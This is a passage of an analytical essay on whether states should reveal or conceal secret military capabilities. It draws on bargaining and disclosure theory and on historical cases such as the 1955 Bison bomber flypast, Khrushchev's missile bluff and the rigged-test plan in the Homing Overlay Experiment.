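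Long explained the article's reasoning in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published it. A state can safely reveal a capability if the state has substitutes for it and the rival would need years to fix the weakness it exploits. If the capability is unique and the fix is easy, the state should keep it a closely guarded secret. A software flaw may take only a few new lines of code to fix, while a noisy submarine may need a new design. Long thought mixed cases were harder to judge.

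In the bargaining example, both questions help an official estimate *d*, the amount A loses by disclosing. This loss is small if the rival responds too slowly or badly to reduce A's chance by much before the dispute ends, or if A has a second weapon that can do the same job once the rival defeats the first. The official has to establish separately whether the rival is making a mistake that disclosure would correct.

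Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, described the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." His description doesn't help an official decide which to do. With Green and Long's questions, the official at least knows what to find out.

### An alleged secret and a released recording

Green and Long illustrate the two extremes with cases from the early 1980s. The first is CANOPY WING, an alleged American electronic warfare programme. According to East German intelligence sources, it was meant to interfere with the Soviet command system, including the control of strategic nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could apparently have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. As the theory predicts, Washington did not signal that it had such a capability.

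This is weak support for the theory. The account of the programme rests on allegations, and Green and Long say only that the Soviets "may have" fixed the weaknesses in their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. A government that kept all its secrets by habit would also have stayed silent. Washington would have had another reason for silence, because a Soviet leadership that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons might have been tempted to use them early.

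The second case is more informative because the government did release secret material. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, and the Soviet government lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted voice communications of the Soviet air defence forces, which showed the Soviets that the Americans could listen to them.

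Green and Long argue that losing the ability to intercept low-level Soviet voice traffic was tolerable because that ability was useful but hardly unique. They add that changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and that the Soviet air defence service was powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. But they say only that this "may have been" why the administration released the intercepts, and they do not quote an official who weighed the decision in those terms.

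The administration wanted to embarrass Moscow, not to change Soviet beliefs about American strength, and the disclosure of the listening capability was a side effect. The case supports Green and Long's account of when a state loses little by disclosing a capability, but it is not an example of deterrence.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

A government can sometimes reveal part of a capability and conceal the rest. Holmes's missile was a simple case, since its range was public and its sensors were secret. Green and Long describe a more elaborate case, in which the United States let the Soviets see that stealth aircraft worked but misled them about the technology. Stealth aircraft use their shape and materials to reflect very little radar energy back to the receiver.

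The deception reportedly began with the Farewell Dossier, documents that French intelligence obtained in the early 1980s. They revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans allegedly used them to learn what the Soviets wanted and to feed them false information. In 1986, possibly with help from the dossier, an American Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information about stealth. One of the campaign's chief architects at the CIA, citing unclassified sources, later claimed that the Pentagon had planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

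The CIA concluded in 1988 that what the Soviets knew about stealth had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research on countermeasures, but it had no evidence that they had built a system that could counter stealth. Green and Long infer that partial disclosure had not yet produced an effective countermeasure and may have strengthened deterrence.

The assessment is good evidence that the Soviets knew stealth was real and had not worked out how to counter it, but much weaker evidence that the deception worked. They might have failed even without the deception, since, as Mahnken puts it, they had "no easy answer" to stealth. It is also hard to know whether what they had learned made them more cautious.

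Partial disclosure is difficult because the details that would best persuade a rival's engineers are often the same ones that would help them build a defence. If a government withholds too much, the rival may react with the disbelief that General Turgidson showed in *Dr. Strangelove*. Partial disclosure works best when the rival can observe an effect, such as its radar failing to track an aircraft, without learning what caused it.

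A weapon's visible design can affect what rivals believe. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck in plain view, while American ships kept their missiles in silos inside the hull. The American design was far superior but looked less impressive, which hurt the United States politically even though nobody had decided to hide anything.

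### Copying, targeting and theft

Green and Long's theory is mainly about a rival that tries to blunt a capability, but a rival may also copy it. Allison and Herzog raised this danger in their 2020 response, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, and Green and Long replied in the same exchange. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, can start even if the disclosure contains no technical details, because other governments learn that the technology works and that the research is worth paying for.

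A countermeasure takes away some of the discloser's advantage, but a copy also gives the rival a new means of attack, and it may spread to states that were never the audience. An official who treats copying as just another response, and asks only how quickly the rival could manage it, would miss this part of the problem. A stealth aircraft that is hard to counter is safe to reveal by Green and Long's test, but if other states can copy it, the discloser may eventually have to defend itself against aircraft that it does not know how to stop either.

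Disclosure can also show a rival where to aim. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons. These agreements need enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but too much monitoring threatens that state's security. Vaynman discussed the same problem in a Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. The information that inspectors use to check one weapon can reveal other capabilities or targets.

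The same problem arises without a treaty. If Arden proved that it had forty missiles by opening its caves to Borland's attaché, Borland would learn where the caves were. The proof would make the landing less attractive to Borland, but knowing the location might make a surprise attack on the caves more attractive. A parade is safer because it shows the missiles away from their hiding places. An official who wants to prove that a weapon exists should therefore look for evidence that reveals as little as possible about where it is kept.

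Long also acknowledged that he and Green could not find a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to keep its secrets in their theory. His example was John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy, which told the Soviets how well the Americans could track Soviet missile submarines. The Americans took some time to work out what had happened.

The bargaining example shows why undetected theft is dangerous. Suppose B steals A's secret and quietly builds a defence that cuts A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. B knows the new figure and will concede at most 0.5. A still believes its chance is 0.7 and demands at least 0.6. Once again no deal is possible, but this time because A is mistaken. A has lost the secret's military value without gaining the political value that disclosure might have brought.

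If a secret is likely to be stolen or leaked soon, the government gives up less by revealing it, and can at least choose the timing and the audience. But officials who assume that every secret will soon leak could reveal ones that would have lasted for decades.

### When the aim is to make the rival spend

Mahnken's framework overlaps with Green and Long's, but he treats a rival's response differently. He suggests that officials consider how important the rival thinks the capability is, how its bureaucracy will react, and how quickly it can counter the capability and with how much effort. He also suggests considering how soon their own side can take the next step, since losing the current weapon matters less if a better one is nearly ready.

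Green and Long treat an adversary's countermeasures as a drawback of disclosure, but in Mahnken's view they can be its purpose. He describes the American decision to reveal two secret stealth planes, the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber, as part of a long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money and time on defence. American investment in bombers had already exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence.

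The method depends on the rival responding badly. A government that calculated carefully would build a defence only if it was worth more than it cost, and the disclosure would then have helped it spend its money well. Mahnken therefore emphasises the rival's bureaucracy, because an air defence service with a large budget and strong political allies may demand an expensive response whether or not it makes sense.

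He also sees some use in disclosing weapons that have little military future. A government could show off an ageing system before retiring it, which is attractive because the secret will soon be worth little anyway. It could also publicise an abandoned research project to draw a rival into a technical dead end, but this is close to a bluff and carries the risk Lewis identified, that rivals will learn to ignore true disclosures as well.

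China's behaviour shows that the best choice can change over time. Mahnken writes that China long concealed its new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response. But in 2015 it paraded the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships, and the DF-26, a longer-range missile nicknamed the "Guam killer" after the US territory in the Pacific. In 2019 it paraded a missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at very high speed.

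The threat of hypersonic weapons has led the Pentagon to investigate new and potentially expensive defences. Mahnken counts such spending as a cost that rivals have imposed on the United States. That is fair if the defences turn out to be poor value, but if they work, China and Russia will have helped to provoke, by revealing their hypersonic weapons, the response that secrecy is meant to delay.

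### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Long was sceptical about saving a disclosure for a crisis. The rival may back down, repair the weakness it has just learned about and revive the dispute two years later. The discloser would then have given up its secret for a two-year delay. Long thought this might sometimes be worthwhile, but that disclosure was generally more useful in peacetime, when a state can secure lasting political gains.

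In December 2024, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a more favourable view of disclosure in a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, they built a mathematical model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender. The two states are long-term rivals, each sees the other's gain as its own loss, and neither knows the other's full strength or resolve. The researchers preferred a model to a set of historical cases because states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the record uneven and biased.

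They found three situations in which it can be rational to reveal a secret capability:

- **As a substitute for military pressure.** One state is much stronger, but its rival acts as if it were not. The stronger state reveals a weapon so that the rival will recalculate and back down without a larger show of force. This does not work well between states of similar strength.
- **To restrain a gambler.** The two sides are about equally strong, but the aggressor is taking a large risk because its leaders feel that they are losing ground. The defender reveals a weapon to show them how dangerous the gamble is and to gain time for negotiation.
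- **To make up for a poor showing elsewhere.** A state's forces have done badly in another war, and rivals have lowered their estimate of its strength. It reveals a new weapon to raise the estimate again.

Jensen and colleagues apply the first two ideas to an imagined Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan. The United States might reveal a secret weapon and send a smaller force instead of aircraft carriers and bombers. The disclosure would fail if Chinese intelligence missed it or did not see it as evidence of a real gap in strength. American diplomats would therefore have to draw attention to it, and officials would need to know a great deal about how Chinese leaders receive and judge military information.

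The argument about gamblers is the least secure. Fearon's proof that there is always a settlement both sides prefer to war assumes that leaders do not like to gamble with defeat. If an aggressor does, correcting its estimate of the odds may not be enough to prevent war. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might have more to do with palace intrigue and economic decline than with military judgment. In that case, revealing a new American weapon would address the wrong problem, and might even persuade Chinese leaders to act before the United States had built more of them.

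In the third situation, since Russia's forces performed poorly in Ukraine, Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States does in the coming years. This would be difficult to test, because more displays after 2022 could be a continuation of an old habit. Vladimir Putin had already presented a series of new nuclear delivery systems, with computer animations, in a speech in March 2018.

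A rival's poor performance can also reduce a state's need to disclose its own capabilities. After the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired a missile at Israel in September 2024, social media accounts probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party claimed that the missile had flown past several American destroyers. Other posts used a commercial wargame to show an imaginary battle in which Chinese ships helped Houthi missile crews. If such messages lower estimates of American power, China can keep its new weapons hidden for longer.

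The CSIS study and Long disagree partly about the value of time. In the bargaining example, suppose B needs two years to build its defence. A reveals its weapon during the crisis, when its chance of winning is still 0.7, and gets a settlement of 0.7. Two years later the defence has cut A's chance to 0.4, and B can demand a new settlement of 0.4. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B may sincerely promise to respect the first agreement, but nobody can force it to do so once it is stronger.

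Disclosure in a crisis therefore makes most sense if A can use the two years to secure what it has won, for example by fortifying the territory, or will have another weapon ready by then. It may also make sense if the rival's opportunity is temporary. It makes much less sense when the dispute is permanent and the fix is quick. The CSIS researchers describe Taiwan as an issue neither side is willing to divide, so an American disclosure there might well postpone the conflict without settling it. Delay could still be very valuable if the alternative were war between nuclear powers.

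The study is an argument about what rational states would do, illustrated mainly with hypothetical crises, so it cannot show how often leaders have behaved this way or whether it worked. Jensen and colleagues warn that pressure to reveal a weapon could cause escalation or give the adversary time to develop a countermeasure.

### When officials cannot see their own secrets

In the bargaining example, A has all the information it needs, including its own chance of winning, B's estimate of that chance and the likely effect of a countermeasure. In a real government, this information is spread among different people. The engineers who built a secret weapon may know how easily a rival could defeat it, intelligence analysts may know what the rival believes, and diplomats may know what it would concede. Secrecy rules can prevent them from sharing what they know with one another.

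The United States protects its most sensitive projects through special access programs, which only a short list of approved people may know about. One covers most information about the B-21 Raider, a new heavy bomber. Someone with access to that program may have no access to secret cyber or space programs. The Pentagon has a few "super-users" who can see all its programs, but Green and Long note that even these users may not see the intelligence agencies' programs. The very few people who routinely see everything are senior and busy.

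Green and Long's first question, whether a capability is unique, is difficult to answer without knowing what other secret capabilities exist. The manager of one program may insist that it is irreplaceable because nobody has told him about a similar program in another agency. Or an official may agree to reveal a capability, believing it has a substitute, when the substitute does not work very well.

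Many players in war games lack access to the relevant secret programs, even when the game is classified, so the organisers may tell them only that a secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". Commanders who have practised this way are poorly prepared to decide whether to use the real capability, let alone whether to show it to a rival.

Extreme secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes points out that people who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions are unlikely to use it well, and that it may not work at all. The 0.7 in A's calculation might then be too high, and A would be risking a war while relying on a weapon that its forces had hardly used.

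Allies complicate the decision further. Long said that joint operations are hard to plan when only some of the allies are allowed to know about a capability. One solution is for a small group with full access to write the plan and hand it to everyone else. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official on the same podcast, described a harsher problem in Afghanistan, where warning an allied patrol about a bomb on its route might expose the source of the intelligence. He credited the American general Stanley McChrystal with replacing "need to know" with "need to share".

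Mahnken observes that classification guidelines and purchasing procedures often determine what a government reveals, without anyone having made an explicit choice. He thinks only leaders at the level of the secretary of defense or the service secretaries can balance the competing interests. He also expects the risks of disclosure to weigh more heavily than its benefits, which are hypothetical. It is usually harder to identify a war that disclosure prevented than a weapon that a rival has learned to defeat.

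Jensen and colleagues criticize a related habit among American intelligence analysts, who tend to assume that more highly classified assessments must be closer to the truth. A rival's leaders may be acting on beliefs they have stated openly, so an analyst who looks only for secrets could miss the mistaken belief that a disclosure is supposed to correct.

Green and Long propose a single committee to oversee secret programs across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with full-time staff who have broad access. Jensen and colleagues want officials to list possible responses and have lawyers review them before a crisis begins. Both proposals would let someone compare several secrets and choose the one whose disclosure would do the least damage. But the committee's staff would be a very valuable target for foreign spies, because one recruit could betray many programs.

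## Making a disclosure believable

Once a government has decided which secret to reveal, it has to convince a rival that has good reason to doubt the disclosure. In the bargaining example, B concedes more of the territory when it thinks A is more likely to win a war. A therefore wants B to believe its chance of winning is 0.7, whether the true chance is 0.7 or 0.4. Because A would announce 0.7 in either case, B learns nothing from the announcement.

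B can reach this conclusion just by noticing that a weak A would make the same claim, even if B doesn't think A is unusually dishonest.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis divided the evidence states give one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning is set by convention, such as a speech or a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that observers think a state could not easily produce without having the capability. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an account of his work, contrasts signals "on the cheap" with indices, which are too costly or too deeply rooted in a state's character to fake easily. Economists use "signal" more broadly and include costly actions.

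A speech about a missile's range is a signal, whereas a missile landing in the ocean 8,000 kilometres away, in front of foreign ships, is an index of its range, because a shorter-range missile would have fallen short. Gilpatric's speech was also a signal, but Khrushchev could check its main claim against his own missile count.

Observers decide what to treat as an index, and they can choose badly. Jervis was particularly interested in how states exploit their mistakes. A government that knows which evidence its rival trusts can produce that evidence, often by arranging real hardware to support a false conclusion.

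There is some evidence that officials give more weight to actions than to words. PoliSciData's *Material Actions Outweigh Words in Diplomatic Crises* summarises a statistical study of more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, which found that material actions influenced policymakers' perceptions more than public or private statements did. The study covers only one crisis, in which officials were mostly trying to judge whether the other side was willing to fight, and that is harder to prove than the existence of a weapon.

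### What each kind of proof gives away

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, an article on Chinese deterrence, mentions parades, press coverage and demonstrations to defence attachés as ways for a state to make its capabilities credible. These and other methods differ in how much they prove and how much they help the rival.

| Means | What the rival can learn | What the discloser gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether they match what the rival already knows | Which facts the discloser has, and perhaps how it got them |
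| A test the rival can observe | That the weapon worked at least once, in conditions the tester chose | Range, speed, flight path and radio transmissions |
| A parade | That the hardware exists, and its rough size | Little beyond its outward shape |
| An inspection | What is in one place on one day | Locations, and sometimes details of the design |
| Use in combat | How the weapon performs against a real enemy | Tactics, and possibly wreckage |
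| A message through the rival's spies | Whatever the spies report, which the rival may trust because it thinks it stole it | The channel, if the rival realises it is a plant |
| A briefing to allies | That the discloser showed its evidence to governments that rely on it | Anything the allies leak |

Combat is usually the most convincing proof of a capability and the hardest to control. Mahnken notes that nobody knew how well the F-117 stealth aircraft would work until it flew in combat. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, was reluctant to use it against Libya because an attack would have revealed that it existed. It performed very well in the 1991 Gulf War. But in 1999 Serbian air defences shot one down. The Serbs put parts of it in a Belgrade museum and reportedly gave other pieces to Russia.

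A weapons test can provoke a quick response. According to Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the Soviet Union decided to develop Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon in 1984. The American tests had convinced Moscow that the weapon was worth copying, though Washington probably did not want that response.

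Governments sometimes make a disclosure look accidental or let the rival find it. China's missile ranges contain realistic mock-ups of American air and naval bases in Japan, which Mahnken considers deliberate displays for passing satellites. An analyst is likely to trust a photograph from his own country's satellite more than one from a Chinese press office. In 2015 Russian television showed a drawing of a nuclear torpedo called Status-6, supposedly by accident, while covering a meeting between Putin and military leaders. A drawing is easy to fake, and viewers who suspected that Russia had staged the accident had no reason to trust the drawing more than a press release.

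Disclosing a capability through spies can make it more believable, because people tend to trust a document more if they had to steal it. Intelligence services know this, and a professional one will ask whether its source had help. The discloser also cannot control what happens to the message as it passes through the rival's intelligence service.

Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, explains how a message involving an ally can be credible even if sending it requires no sacrifice. When a powerful state speaks up for a weaker "protégé" in a dispute, the protégé may expect help and refuse to compromise, so a state that did not intend to help would have a reason to keep quiet. The theory concerns intentions, but it suggests a partial test for capabilities. If the United States shows an ally its new missile defences and the ally then stands up to threats it used to give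 in to, the ally at least believes the defences work.

Whether a disclosure is believed also depends on who delivers it. In October 1950, during the Korean War, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. The warning was true and reached Washington, but American officials discounted it, partly because they distrusted the ambassador.

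### When silence looks like weakness

If a state could prove its strength but chooses not to, its rival may draw a conclusion from that choice alone. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this problem for sellers who know the quality of their products and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing. Their argument also applies to military strength.

Suppose a state's strength is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and its rival thinks each equally likely. The state knows its own strength and can prove it or stay silent, but it cannot fake a proof. The rival concedes an amount equal to the strength it expects the state to have, so whatever its strength, the state wants the rival's estimate to be as high as possible.

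In the simplest case, a state loses nothing by proving its strength, and each strength from 1 to 5 is equally likely. If all states stayed silent, the rival would estimate their strength at the average, 3. States of strength 4 and 5 would do better by proving theirs. The rival can work this out, so it concludes that a silent state must have a strength of 1, 2 or 3 and lowers its estimate to 2. A state of strength 3 now gains by disclosing its strength. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a state of strength 2 discloses as well. In the end the rival assumes that any silent state has a strength of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

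Now suppose that a state loses 1.2 by proving its strength. A state of strength 5 is then left with 3.8, a state of strength 4 with 2.8, and a state of strength 3 with 1.8. If the rival starts with an estimate of 3 for silent states, only the state of strength 5 gains by disclosing. The average of the other four is 2.5, so the state of strength 4 then discloses too. The average of the remaining three is 2, which is more than the 1.8 that a state of strength 3 could get by disclosing, so the process stops. States of strength 1 to 3 stay silent, and the rival treats each of them as a 2, underestimating the strongest and overestimating the weakest.

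Where disclosure stops depends somewhat on how suspicious the rival is initially. If the rival had assumed from the start that only 1s and 2s stay silent, it would estimate a silent opponent's strength at 1.5, and a 3 would disclose to avoid that estimate. But a 2 would never disclose, because doing so would leave it with a strength of only 0.8, less than the lowest the rival could assign it.

### Why military silence is hard to read

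The example assumes that every state loses the same amount by proving its strength. In military affairs the strongest state may have the most to lose, because its strength may depend on a clandestine capability. Suppose a state of strength 5 would lose 3 instead of 1.2, because proof would show the rival how to build a defence. It would be left with 2, and a state of strength 4, which still loses 1.2, would be left with 2.8. Both would do better if everyone stayed silent, since each would then get 3. Nobody discloses, and the rival cannot take silence as a sign of weakness because the strongest states are silent too. Green and Long describe this trade-off.

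The rival may also not know whether a state can prove its strength. The state's secrecy laws may forbid disclosure, or it may have no safe way to demonstrate the weapon. Suppose proof is free again, but half the states at every level of strength cannot give it. States of strength 3, 4 and 5 that can prove their strength still do so. The silent group then contains all the 1s and 2s and half of the 3s, 4s and 5s, and its average strength is about 2.6. A 2 therefore does better by staying silent than by proving that it is a 2. This means a state that normally keeps everything secret can stay silent about a weakness without arousing much suspicion.

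A state planning a surprise attack may want to look weak. After Zhou's warning in 1950, Chinese troops crossed into Korea at night and hid during the day. A visible build-up might have made the warning credible, but China would have lost the advantage of surprise. American officials who saw few signs of preparation took this as a reason to doubt that China would fight.

These problems would be smaller if states could prove a capability while revealing less about it. For example, a researcher who finds a software flaw can publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint that commits the researcher to a description of the flaw without revealing it, but a navy has no equally simple way to prove that a submarine is quiet.

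### The bombers that flew past twice

American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers over Moscow in July 1955, but there were probably only 18. In the usual account, ten flew past the reviewing stand, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more. Mahnken describes the display as a calculated attempt to make the fleet look much larger than it was.

The bombers were real, and the flypast was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build them. But the attachés mistakenly assumed that each bomber they saw was a different one, and the Air Force then multiplied this error in its forecast.

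The flypast made the Soviet Union look like a serious rival in long-range bombers at little cost. It misled American intelligence, and the public debate that followed alarmed Congress. President Eisenhower was sceptical of the supposed bomber gap but could not disprove it. The US Air Force used the gap to argue for faster production of its B-52 bomber and eventually received almost 750 of them. It would have bought many anyway, but the flypast gave it an argument for widening a lead the United States already had. The Bison lacked the range to attack much of the United States and return, and the Soviets built only 93 of all versions before production ended in 1963.

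The first photographs did not expose the trick. In July 1956 a U-2 found the whole fleet of 30 Bisons at one airfield, but analysts assumed that other bomber bases held similar numbers. Later flights found no Bisons at the other bases, and the tail numbers pointed to slower production. In December 1959 a British pilot flying a U-2 took what Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, called "a million-dollar photo" of the bomber factory at Kuybyshev. The pictures from that flight showed that the Soviets could not have produced the fleet that the Air Force feared.

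### Khrushchev's missiles

Khrushchev's missile bluff also began with a real capability. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was the booster for the Soviet intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union carried out a series of missile tests at about the same time. The launch and the tests were strong indices that it could build such a missile. Khrushchev then claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing them, boasting that they came off the line like sausages, but he offered no comparable evidence of mass production.

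Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates at the time, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986) that Khrushchev's exaggerated boasting "deceived us somewhat". But he gave other reasons too. Analysts were convinced that Soviet leaders wanted to threaten the United States as soon as possible, and they had good information about missile tests but very little about missiles in the field.

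This lack of information protected Khrushchev. Stoertz said that negative evidence was hard to deal with because "you never know what it means." When Khrushchev made rocket threats during the Suez crisis of 1956, Dulles asked his analysts whether to take them seriously. They answered that the Soviets had probably deployed shorter-range missiles but that the CIA had probably failed to find them. After early 1958 there were long pauses in the Soviets' intercontinental missile tests, which the CIA took as signs of a slower programme. The Air Force thought the Soviets had stopped testing because they were getting ready to deploy, while the Army and Navy thought there was probably no deployment.

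By the reasoning in the unravelling example, the rival would have lowered its estimate of Soviet strength because Khrushchev never proved his missile numbers. But the Soviet Union hid its weak and strong programmes alike, so his failure to show missiles was not very informative.

The boasts fooled American analysts, politicians and much of the public. They gave Khrushchev prestige and made his threats over Berlin harder to dismiss, though the Western powers did not leave the city. They also encouraged the United States to build weapons to counter a Soviet force that did not exist. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. As with the bombers, no one can say how many it would have built without the scare.

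Satellites and Penkovsky exposed the bluff in 1961, but Stoertz also credits the less famous discovery that operational missile sites closely resembled the launch facilities at the Soviet test range. If a clear photograph of a suspected area showed nothing similar, analysts could treat it as evidence that there were no missiles there. Some Air Force officers still argued that a launcher could look like anything and that hundreds might be hidden.

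### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984 to show that an interceptor could destroy a ballistic missile's warhead by colliding with it. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target in June 1984. By then the tests were part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles.

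In August 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the successful test. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former Reagan officials described a deception programme that helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. The false information also reached Congress and helped persuade it to pay for missile defence. One source said a beacon on the target had guided the interceptor.

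Officials familiar with the tests denied this. In *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, a September 1993 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, the former defense official Frank Gaffney objected that the interceptor had no receiver to detect a beacon. The Army's former missile defense commander said the hit was genuine. Weinberger said there had been no reason to deceive the Soviets, because they "knew what we were doing".

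Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, then examined the records and confirmed in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) a plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet beliefs about American missile defence. According to Mahnken, the test directors would have blown up the target if the interceptor came close enough. The plan was in place for the first two tests, but the interceptors missed by too much for it to be used. The Pentagon dropped it before the third.

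GAO also concluded that the fourth interceptor had really hit the target, using its own infrared sensor and no beacon. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work, but the Pentagon did not tell Congress about the change or the deception plan. Mahnken's account differs in saying that the plan continued through the third test. GAO's version is probably more reliable because its investigators worked from the test records.

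It is therefore hard to say that the deception plan fooled anyone in Moscow. The Pentagon never faked a hit, and the one it announced was real. There is a stronger case that Congress was misled, since it did not know how much help the sensor had received.

Podvig's account, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, also casts doubt on the tens of billions. The Soviet government approved two very large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons in July 1985, but many of the projects were older, and the defence industry was using Star Wars to get money for them. By 1987 Soviet planners had turned to cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and missiles whose engines would burn for a shorter time, and work on many of the more exotic projects had slowed or stopped.

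Podvig also describes a Soviet commission, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which concluded that prototype laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. This suggests that Soviet experts were not easily impressed, but it does not show what they thought of the Army's interceptor, which used no beam. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders took Reagan's announcement as a real threat. This shows that they were worried about the programme as a whole, but Reagan made the announcement more than a year before the successful test.

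Mahnken lists several reasons for abandoning the deception. The plan was hard to manage, and after two clear misses it would have been difficult to present the system as reliable. If the Soviets had discovered the deception, they might also have begun to doubt American technology in general. The plan caused similar doubt in the United States in 1993, when its existence made a real success look like a fraud.

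### A missile strike and a parade

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin announced the strike on television the same day and said no existing defence could stop the missile. Videos showed six groups of bright objects falling on the city. Ukrainian officials said the warheads appeared to carry no explosives. The Pentagon said the missile was based on an older Russian design, the RS-26.

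Outside analysts could conclude that Russia had a missile that had worked at least once and could release several warheads over a target. They could not tell how many Russia had or how reliably the warheads would hit a small target. They also could not test Putin's claim about defences, because Ukraine had no system designed to stop missiles of that kind. The demonstration also had a disadvantage for Russia, because it left wreckage for Ukrainian investigators to study.

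China revealed much less at its parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, where it displayed nuclear missiles for launch from land, submarines and aircraft together for the first time. Observers could measure the vehicles and missile containers in photographs, but they could not see what was inside the containers or tell how many missiles were in service or how well they worked. The launcher for the new DF-61 missile looked much like that of the older DF-41, so it was hard to tell how much had changed.

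Holmes applies Edward Luttwak's description of modern weapons as "black boxes" in peacetime to China's destroyers, which look like their American counterparts but may or may not perform like them. He thinks China is wise to leave the question open. Doing so works well for making the United States cautious, but less well for correcting a specific American mistake. An analyst who doubts that China's missiles are reliable can still doubt it after seeing them in a parade.

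### Public statements and private messages

A public disclosure, like Arden's parade, extends common knowledge to allies and voters. But this audience also makes it harder for the rival to back down, because everyone can see why it is doing so.

A private message lets the rival change course and offer its own explanation. If Arden privately showed Borland's attaché its missiles, away from the caves, Borland could cancel the landing and announce that it had always preferred negotiation. But Borland's public and Arden's allies would not know about the missiles, and Borland could go on threatening those allies.

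*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes how Germany used private and rather noncommittal diplomatic messages to convince Russia that it was more willing to fight for Austria than Russia had thought. Many theories of diplomacy imply that such messages should not persuade anyone, since a government does not lose its voters' support by breaking a private promise. One plausible reason these messages worked is that sending them was risky even in private, because Russia might look for other allies if it could no longer count on Germany.

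That case was about intentions. A rival still has little reason to believe a private claim about a weapon without evidence, but privacy can make the evidence easier to provide. A government can show a rival's expert a photograph or a test result that it would never publish, although it must assume that the expert will report every detail.

Private messages also avoid some of the suspicion that public ones arouse. A rival may dismiss a minister's speech about new missiles as an appeal to voters or a bid for a larger budget. In the Kremlin, President Nixon told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to rely on what Nixon said privately and not on what anyone else told him. But a rival's leaders can ignore a private warning, or keep it from their colleagues, much more easily than a public one.

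When time allows, a government can start in private and go public only if the rival does not respond. Starting in private lets it publish later if needed, without first humiliating the rival in a speech it cannot withdraw.

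## Judging whether a disclosure worked

After a government discloses a capability, in public or in private, it will want to know whether the result was worth giving up the secret. It needs to find out whether the message reached the adversary's decision-makers, whether they believed it, whether they then behaved differently, and whether the disclosure caused the change.

### What counts as evidence

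It is usually easy to tell whether a disclosure reached the rival. A reply or an intercepted report from the rival's embassy that mentions the disclosure shows that it did. Heavy press coverage is weaker evidence, since the rival's leaders may never see it.

The best evidence of what an adversary believes is what its leaders tell their own colleagues and what its planners assume. Foreign governments rarely see such records at the time, and historians may wait forty years for them. Public statements are poor evidence, as Stalin's pretended indifference to the atomic bomb showed. Private remarks can also mislead if the speaker is defending a decision that has gone wrong.

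Officials can look for changes in a rival's troop movements, alert levels, deadlines, negotiating positions and budgets, but they need a record of its behaviour before the disclosure for comparison. Weapons programmes are especially easy to misread, because a missile that enters service two years after a disclosure was probably in development long before it.

The first way to check whether a disclosure caused a rival to change course is to compare the dates. If the rival changed course before the disclosure, the disclosure was not the cause, unless the rival learned of it in advance. Officials then have to ask what else happened at the time and what the rival would have done without the disclosure.

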